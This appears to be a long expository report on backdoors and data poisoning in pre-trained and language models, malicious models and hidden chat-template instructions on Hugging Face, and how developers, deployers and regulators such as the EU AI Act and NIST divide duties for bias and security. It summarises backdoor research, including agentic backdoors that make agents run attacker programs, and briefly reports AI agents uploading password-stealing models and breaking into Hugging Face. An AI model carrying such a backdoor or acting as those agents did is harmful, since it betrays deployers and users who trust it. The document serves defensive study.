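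A backdoor is hard to find. If its trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. Anyone who saw a backdoor at work would call it a fault, but testers may never see it. This differs from bias, where testers can often see the behaviour but can't tell whether it is unfair.

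### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise US traffic signs and planted a backdoor in it. When a stop sign carried a small sticker, the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign more than 90% of the time. It also mislabelled a real stop sign near their office as a speed limit sign when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

They then adapted a backdoored US model to Swedish signs, as a deployer might, by retraining only the final layers on clean images. The table shows the percentage of Swedish signs that each adapted model classified correctly.

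| Original US model | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Strengthened backdoor | 68.3 | 45.1 |

The backdoor survived adaptation but was weaker than in the original model, where the trigger had cut accuracy on US signs to as little as 1.3%. Gu and colleagues' main result, a fall in accuracy of 25 percentage points, comes from the strengthened version, which is also less accurate on clean signs. The ordinary backdoored model is more worrying in one respect, because it was more accurate on clean signs than the model without a backdoor, so a deployer who compared the two would probably have chosen it.

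Bias also tends to persist when deployers retrain only the final layers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested a harder case, in which the deployer retrains every weight. They tampered with Google's language model BERT, then fine-tuned it to judge film reviews, detect toxic posts and filter spam. They measured how often the trigger made the model label a negative review positive, or let a toxic post or spam email through. The table gives these success rates for their strongest method, in per cent.

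| Task | Attacker had the deployer's data | Attacker had only similar data |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic posts | 100 | 96.7–100 |
| Spam | 57.8 | 60.5 |

Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed, at about 92% compared with 92.9% for a model that had not been tampered with. The 60.5% result for spam is less impressive, because that model's score on clean emails fell from 99.0 to 68.8 on a measure that combines missed spam and false alarms. A deployer would have noticed that drop.

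The triggers were rare words. Like the headscarf in the earlier example, they hardly ever appear in fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning barely changed the weights attached to them.

Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers. The model classified any negative review that contained one of the names as positive. This planted bias would be hard to tell from an accidental one, because models also pick up opinions about companies from the web. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites a similar attack on a language model, in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%.

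In both early experiments, the attacker knew roughly what the deployer would do. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, designed an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. Their backdoor gives every text that contains the trigger the same representation, regardless of its other content. A classifier that a deployer adds later therefore receives the same input for all these texts and gives the same answer.

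The researchers tested the attack on 12 classification data sets. With product reviews and abusive posts, an attacker had to insert the trigger between 1.0 and 1.5 times on average to change the answer. Spam emails, which are much longer, needed five or six insertions, which a reader might notice. The attacker can't know in advance which answer a trigger will produce, so the researchers planted several triggers. Eight triggers reached 95% of the categories in a four-category news task, but only 68% in a nine-category YouTube task. Hugging Face confirmed the threat after the researchers uploaded a backdoored model there.

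Not knowing how a pre-trained model will be used is less of an obstacle to an attacker than to a developer who wants to guarantee fairness, because the attacker needs only one wrong answer on an input they choose, while the guarantee has to hold for every classifier later built on the model.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

These attackers tampered with the model and then had to persuade people to download it. An attacker who poisons web text could instead affect a model that an honest developer trains. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set.

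Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data an attacker poisons hardly matters, because attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The biggest models had seemed protected because poisoning even 0.1% of their training data would take an enormous amount of text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models more text, as is normal practice. Each data set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

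Perplexity, which is exp(average loss per token), measured the attack's success. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no such effect. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

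One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the additional clean text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish does little harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a successful attack made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

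The table compares a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, with an ordinary-looking file path that may already be on the victim's computer. It shows the percentage of test prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9 | 4.0 |
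| 4 billion weights | 92.7 | 10.5 |

If p is the chance of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)³². An average p of 8% would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. Counting this way is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but the figure doesn't mean that the agent obeys the attacker nine times out of ten.

This experiment also used far more poisoned documents than the earlier one, about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably take over an agent. The rise with model size is still worrying, because leading models are much larger than the ones tested.

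### Why the unknown context hurts the defender

A developer can't test every later task, and some backdoors have no visible effect until the model has a task. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attack rarely worked on the base models but emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them the format of an agent's conversations. A developer could therefore test a base model thoroughly, publish its weights, and still pass on a backdoor that appears only after someone else trains the model further.

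General tests of ability wouldn't have revealed the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Deployers know the task, but they receive billions of weights and usually can't see the training data or find out who could have altered it. *BadPre* (2021) points out that fine-tuning won't remove a backdoor because the deployer has no malicious examples to check the model against. Correcting a bias is easier. Wang and Russakovsky could shrink a gender gap by adding a few photographs because they knew which ones were missing.

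### Protections on Hugging Face

Many deployers get their models from a hub, so the hub's security affects all of them. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 engineers who use Hugging Face and examined 63,182 model packages from August 2022. Almost all the engineers considered a model's popularity, partly as a sign that other people trust it. Ten complained of missing information, and only three raised security or privacy risks.

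The site already had several protections, but few people used them:

- Contributors could sign their changes cryptographically, which proves who made them. Only 132 packages (0.21%) contained signed changes.
- Organisations could prove that they controlled the web domain they named. Only 199 of 6,243 (3.19%) had done so, which made it easier to impersonate the rest.
- An automatic virus scanner checked the files. It flagged none of the packages.

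Anyone with permission to edit one of an organisation's models could also edit all the others, so one stolen account could compromise every model the organisation had published.

Hugging Face has since grown about fiftyfold, and attackers have used it to distribute malicious models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Some had a Windows program hidden in the model file. Others had an altered chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The altered templates added instructions that users couldn't see, such as an order to run a command. Hugging Face blocked the five models within days, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für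 Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share, and downloading a model does not make someone a victim, though the title suggests it does. But the scan covered only one file format, GGUF, and looked for malicious additions to the file rather than backdoors in the weights. Düzgün also publishes the scanning tool and so has a reason to stress the danger.

In a different kind of attack two days before the scan, an AI agent uploaded fake models to Hugging Face that steal passwords and keys from anyone who loads them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on research by the security company JFrog. Hugging Face showed no warning for one of the models. It disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

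The software around the models has also had security flaws. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that let malicious models run code. Nearly two months later, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three more in the company's Diffusers library, which had a safeguard against this kind of attack. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*).

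### How well the defences work

Scanning works best against malicious code, because a scanner can check for known tricks without analyzing what the model has learned. Even so, Düzgün warns that antivirus programs miss a compressed program inside a model file. A stricter file format may offer more protection. Software that loads the safetensors format rejects any file with unexplained extra data, so an attacker can't hide a program at the end of the file. The format doesn't stop a malicious chat template, which can accompany a model in any common format.

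Backdoors in the weights are much harder to scan for. Kurita and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary and looked for rare words that changed the model's answers unusually often. The triggers stood out for film reviews and toxic posts, but less clearly for spam, where the attack was weaker. The researchers expected this check to work less well on triggers of several words. *BadPre* cites evidence that Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection tool, could not find backdoors in pre-trained language models. These results are several years old and don't show how well newer tools perform.

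Signing shows that a file comes from a particular person and that nobody has changed it since, but this only helps if somebody checks. On an earlier model hub, Gu and colleagues found a popular model whose file didn't match its published checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The model had 24 comments, and none mentioned the mismatch. An innocent update probably caused it, but a malicious replacement could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

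A signature also doesn't rule out flaws the signer doesn't know about. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web text, the model's signature will still be valid.

Developers can address that problem by using provenance records, which show where training data came from, to favour trusted sources and filter the rest. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because so little is enough and theirs reads like ordinary technical prose. This seems too pessimistic for small attacks. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 60% of them would have stopped the smaller successful attack. The attacker could respond by posting 625 documents, and a filter that caught 99% would raise the number to 25,000. Filtering therefore forces attackers to produce more text, though this takes little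 effort. *Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes rewriting the training data instead, to remove the poison even if nobody has identified it.

The evidence on whether retraining removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Kurita and colleagues got a similar effect by fine-tuning with larger changes to the weights at each step. The backdoor's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to between 50% and 63%, but the same settings lowered a clean model's accuracy by about two points. On toxic posts, the success rate stayed above 80%. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the ordinary trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last.

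*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes backdoors designed to survive retraining and two other common defences, in systems that read brain scans and heart recordings. *Be Kind, Rewrite* concludes that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model. Fine-tuning can even weaken the developer's safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards.

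Since no method reliably finds or removes a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what it can do. A deployer can run an agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. The deployer can set these limits without knowing the trigger, based on what the application is supposed to do. The researchers did not measure how well this works. It would also do little for a classifier such as a spam filter, because a monitor would not flag one missed email as unusual.

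## How developers and deployers divide the work of controlling bias

When a model's output is biased, the deployer can find out about the people it affects, but most changes to the model have to be made by the developer, which knows little about those people. Security work is divided in a similar way, since a deployer that can't find a backdoor in an agent can still limit the agent's permissions because it knows what the agent is for.

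LinkedIn's engineers, for instance, could write the criteria for a good fit and compare the labels that different groups of members received, but they could not look up what the proprietary model had learned about women engineers. The company that ran the model could have retrained it but could not know who got an interview.

### Who should have the main duty

The best argument for putting most duties on developers is that one correction reaches every deployer, including those with no money or expertise. When deployers share a model, its errors also do more harm to the people they affect. Suppose ten employers use different screening tools, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake every time,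 the chance is 20%. Researchers call this danger algorithmic homogenisation, and Vyoma Raman and colleagues discuss it in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*.

The main objection is that a developer may not know what to correct. Raman and colleagues give the example of racially restrictive covenants, old clauses in American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a house. Historians and officials want to find these clauses, but a model that has learned to avoid racist language may be useless for the job.

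Deployers are more likely than developers to know what needs correcting. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed an engineer whose speech recognition product was for children in several rural areas. The engineer's team worked with local organisations to record the children's accents and used the recordings to improve the model. The developer of a general speech model would have had little reason to collect these recordings.

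But many deployers are too small to notice a bias in their own records. Suppose that an employer has 100 applicants a year from each of two equally qualified groups, and that its tool tends to shortlist 20% of one group and 15% of the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.054

Chance alone therefore often produces a gap of 5 points, and a standard significance test would detect the bias in only about one year in seven. If fifty such employers pooled their records, they would almost certainly detect it, but they would first have to know that they all used the same model. An employer can also swap the names on résumés, as researchers do. This requires fewer real applicants but tests only the model's answers, not what recruiters do with them.

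Sharing the duties gives each task to whoever is better able to do it, but it also lets each side blame the other. If a hiring tool rejects too many women, the deployer can point to the model and the developer can point to the deployer's prompt. A shared system therefore has to specify who does what.

### Rules about process instead of outcomes

A law about one kind of decision can require a particular outcome, such as selection rates that meet the 80% rule. Raman and colleagues argue that no such figure makes sense for a general-purpose model, whose context of use is not yet known, so rules should instead specify what developers and deployers must each investigate and disclose.

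Developers would study how their training choices affect fairness later, including which biases survive fine-tuning, what kind of fine-tuning removes them, and whether safeguards withstand attempts to break them. A developer that can't afford this research would disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Developers would also disclose which deployers they supply and in what fields, so that investigators could trace a biased decision to its source and notice when one model dominates a sensitive field. The same duties would apply to model hubs such as Hugging Face.

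Deployers would disclose three things:

- which social groups their users belong to, so that auditors can see where the model works badly;
- how the system stores information about users and adapts its answers to them, since adapting to someone's name may amount to stereotyping;
- what they use the model for, and whether they have modified it.

Some of this information could go only to auditors or government agencies. Deployers would also test the system before and after release, with both real and artificial data, and let outsiders test it. These methods find different problems. Reports from users, for example, reveal failures that nobody predicted, but they can miss bias because a rejected applicant seldom knows that the model would have accepted the same résumé under another name.

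The proposal gives developers mostly indirect duties, although they would still have to fix obvious faults, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive. Raman and colleagues justify this division because researchers don't yet understand how bias passes from a model to applications. This is a fair reason when deployers retrain the whole model on good data, but a weaker one when they only write prompts, which usually leave the pattern of stereotypes in place. It would then be reasonable to expect the developer to reduce the bias as well as study it.

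Developers that publish their weights, such as Alibaba, couldn't disclose everyone who uses their models, so that information would have to come from deployers.

A more general objection to process rules is that a company can follow them without reducing bias. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability and can do harm. For instance, records of users' nationality or sexuality could help a hostile government find people. They argue for disclosure by citing a handful of cases where published audits led companies to change their models or led to the suspension of predictive policing systems.

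Rules about process and outcomes can also work together. A developer may not know how people will use its model, but an employer that uses it to screen applicants for nursing jobs does know, so the argument against setting a numerical limit doesn't apply to the employer. A law could require research and disclosure from the developer and limit the gap between groups in the employer's selection rates.

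### Model cards and statements of intended use

Developers already have a common format for describing their models, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that covers what the model is for, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail.

The statement of intended use is especially important for controlling bias, because deployers learn from it which contexts the developer had in mind. The card for a credit-scoring model might limit the model's use to personal loans in one country. The developer of a general-purpose model has a commercial reason to write a broad statement such as "research and commercial use", which excludes almost nothing.

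Many model cards contain even less. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected every card on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on subjects such as risks, bias, limitations and misuse.

| | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards with real information in that section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
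| Cards whose risk section was not a copy of another | 2,672 | 0.6% |

In 52,983 cards, the risk section was just the default template, which nobody had filled in.

Rao and colleagues report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, but that fall may not be real, because they give two totals for 2022 and the lower one also works out at 14%. The sections were, however, less likely to contain real information about risks in 2024. By the lower total, about 13% of all cards had such information in 2022, compared with 2.1% in 2024.

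In these figures, an abandoned hobby project counts the same as a model with millions of users. Models whose cards had their own risk section averaged about 118,500 downloads, so the count of empty cards probably overstates their importance. A deployer that chooses a well-known model is more likely to find a completed card.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract each risk from the cards and sort it by type. They checked samples by hand and agreed with 90% of the extractions and 84% of the classifications. They compared the results with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The table shows how common each type of risk was in the cards and in the database.

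| Type of risk or harm | Risks in model cards | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers who describe risks write about bias more than any other risk. The lower figure for incidents doesn't show that they worry too much about bias, because the database relies on news reports, which usually don't cover a model that quietly ranks some applicants lower as they would a deepfake fraud. The gap for malicious use is more informative, since it suggests that developers think more about how a model fails than about what people do with it.

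The descriptions are often too vague to help a deployer. In one, the only warning is that a model "makes mistakes". Rao and colleagues argue that a description of a risk should at least specify the situation in which harm might occur. A developer can't do this for every use, but it can report the situations it has tested. For instance, it could state in a card that a model treated Black and white applicants for technology jobs almost equally until the prompt described a real employer. That would help an employer much more than a general warning about bias.

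### What deployers do in practice

Engineers who build products on pre-trained models generally know that bias is a problem. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 of them, and 13 raised concerns about harmful, biased or inappropriate output. In a survey of 86 others, 78% rated this concern as very or extremely important.

They were less thorough when choosing a model. Only five of the 16 described looking up information about a model's ethics or reliability, and three described examining the data behind it. Eight said they relied on the companies that supply models to follow good practice. Fourteen tested for safety, but their methods ranged from asking a few random questions to having another model grade large numbers of answers. Of the eight practices covered in the survey, respondents collected user feedback about safety least often, and about one in eight never did.

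Developers are partly at fault, since 84% of respondents agreed that poor documentation makes safety harder to manage. Documentation cards are usually blank, so deployers have little reason to read them, and because few people read them, developers have little reason to complete them. The interviews suggest that documentation can also be used to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, which is how one engineer described disclaimers.

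Respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use least important, at 4.21 out of 5, yet it played a part in 270 (31%) of the 874 incidents that Gao and colleagues examined. In one typical case, a company automated layoffs without human oversight. This mismatch is worrying because unintended use is a common way for a model to end up in a context that nobody has tested.

The sample may not be typical. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, of whom 13 turned up for an interview, then recruited five more through personal contacts and discarded two interviews. Engineers who agree to talk about safety for an hour probably care about it more than most, so ordinary practice may be worse. The questions covered safety in general, so the results don't show how many deployers test specifically for bias.

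### How the EU's AI Act assigns duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes three roles. Alibaba, for example, is the provider of a general-purpose model. If LinkedIn builds a tool for recruiters on that model, LinkedIn is the provider of an AI system. An employer that uses the tool is its deployer. So the company that most researchers would call the deployer is often a provider under the Act, and its customer is the deployer.

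The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, most of which are classified by their intended purpose. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding school admissions, and a tool intended for one of these is normally high-risk. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, even if people often use it for hiring, because its provider has not given it that purpose.

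The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. Raman and colleagues note that an early draft would have required data free of errors, but lawmakers softened it, and the final version requires this only "to the best extent possible". A company that builds a hiring tool on Qwen2.5 can check its own fine-tuning and test data, but not the web text used in pre-training, which it has never seen.

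Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign a competent person to oversee it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. Most private employers don't have to make this assessment, although they usually know more about their applicants than the provider does.

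Human oversight may also achieve less than lawmakers expect. New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted tools with human oversight, but Raman and colleagues cite studies in which such oversight often failed to prevent bias.

The rules for providers of general-purpose models mostly require documents. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy, prepare technical documentation for regulators, and give information to companies that want to build on the model. Under the Act's annexes, regulators can ask for the provider's methods of detecting bias in the training data, but the companies that build on the model, which could make most use of this information, have no right to it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the documents for regulators or for these companies unless the model poses a systemic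 risk, a category for the most powerful models.

Raman and colleagues complain that the Act's criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety more than bias. This seems unfair, because the rules for those systems cover hiring and lending and require checks for discrimination. The complaint applies better to the rules for general-purpose models.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk when the employer bought it, but its new purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then manage the system's risks, test it and document it.

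This is sensible in principle, because the employer chose the use that created the risk. It also addresses the developer's complaint that nobody can foresee every application. But the employer may have no engineers and depends on the original provider for information about the system.

The Act generally requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave an employer with all the duties and no right to the provider's help. If the provider can see from its records that many customers use the system for hiring anyway, the prohibition protects the provider more than it protects applicants.

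Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of the general-purpose model itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples uses far less than that.

Classification by purpose also leaves gaps. A private landlord who uses a model to decide which tenants to evict may do serious harm, but the Act's list does not include evictions by private landlords.

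### The Code of Practice and the 2026 delay

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, explain that the Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

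6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

By this estimate, training a model with 7 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Such a model could still screen applicants for thousands of employers. Raman and colleagues argue that computing power is a poor guide to unfairness, because even a simple statistical formula can discriminate severely in lending or hiring. They would base the rules on how serious the harm is, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it affects and which groups suffer most.

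Even for the largest models, the Code gives bias lower priority than four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination, but have much more discretion about these.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure for how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues, who wrote their catalogue of risks partly for use in such codes, argue that deciding which risks are acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They think a company's engineers and managers should find out what society considers acceptable rather than decide alone.

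The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

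For now, the Act therefore regulates the companies that know least about the context of use, while the main duties of deployers, which know it best, don't yet apply. Deployers such as employers and banks remain subject to older laws that prohibit discrimination but don't entitle a rejected applicant to see the test results that might reveal it.

### The voluntary approach in the United States

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for any use of AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping addresses the problem of unknown context most directly, because it involves working out where and how people will use a system before measuring its risks.

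An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists the use of pre-trained models among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. According to NIST, these models can improve accuracy and resilience, but they can also increase statistical uncertainty and "cause issues with bias management". NIST also notes that data may lose their connection to the context they were collected for. It says earlier guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias or deal with models that developers train in one field and others fine-tune for another.

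The framework is more useful for identifying this problem than for deciding who should solve it. It recognises that a supplier and its customer may tolerate different levels of risk, and that the supplier's technology may be opaque. But because it is voluntary, a deployer can't use it to make a developer hand over test results.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That list does not include "harmful bias", so the warning about pre-trained models could stay, but the new version may well treat fairness differently. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

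### A draft standard for model documentation

NIST is also working on a standard that could make model cards more consistent. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first draft, came out in July 2026. It contains a basic template for any model and a more detailed default version, called a profile. The table shows how the template and the profile treat the information that matters most for bias.

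| Information | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Uses for which the model is known to be unsuitable | No separate field | Optional |
| Organisations that deploy the model | No separate field | Optional |
| Overall and broken-down performance results | No separate field | Optional |
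| Analysis of risks and impacts | No separate field | Recommended if the public record links harm to this model or similar ones |

The standard would be voluntary, so a developer would have to supply the "required" information only to claim that it follows the standard. No field is specifically about bias. A developer could follow the basic template without stating what its model is for or whether anyone has tested it.

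The draft covers models and data sets but not whole AI systems, because Amironesei and Dunietz judge that practices for documenting systems are less mature. It therefore has no template for documenting a deployer's prompts, filters and human review procedures, although these can determine whether a model's output is fair.

Anyone may add the missing context by writing a profile for a particular field or country, which can make optional information required. For example, an association of employers could write a profile for hiring that requires selection rates for each group. A developer could then test its model for hiring without knowing which employers would use it, and employers could compare models using the same information.

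NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit a final version to international standards bodies. The blank cards on Hugging Face suggest that a template alone will achieve little. Large customers, such as banks or hospitals, could make the template more effective without waiting for a law by refusing to buy a model until the developer has completed the parts that concern their use.
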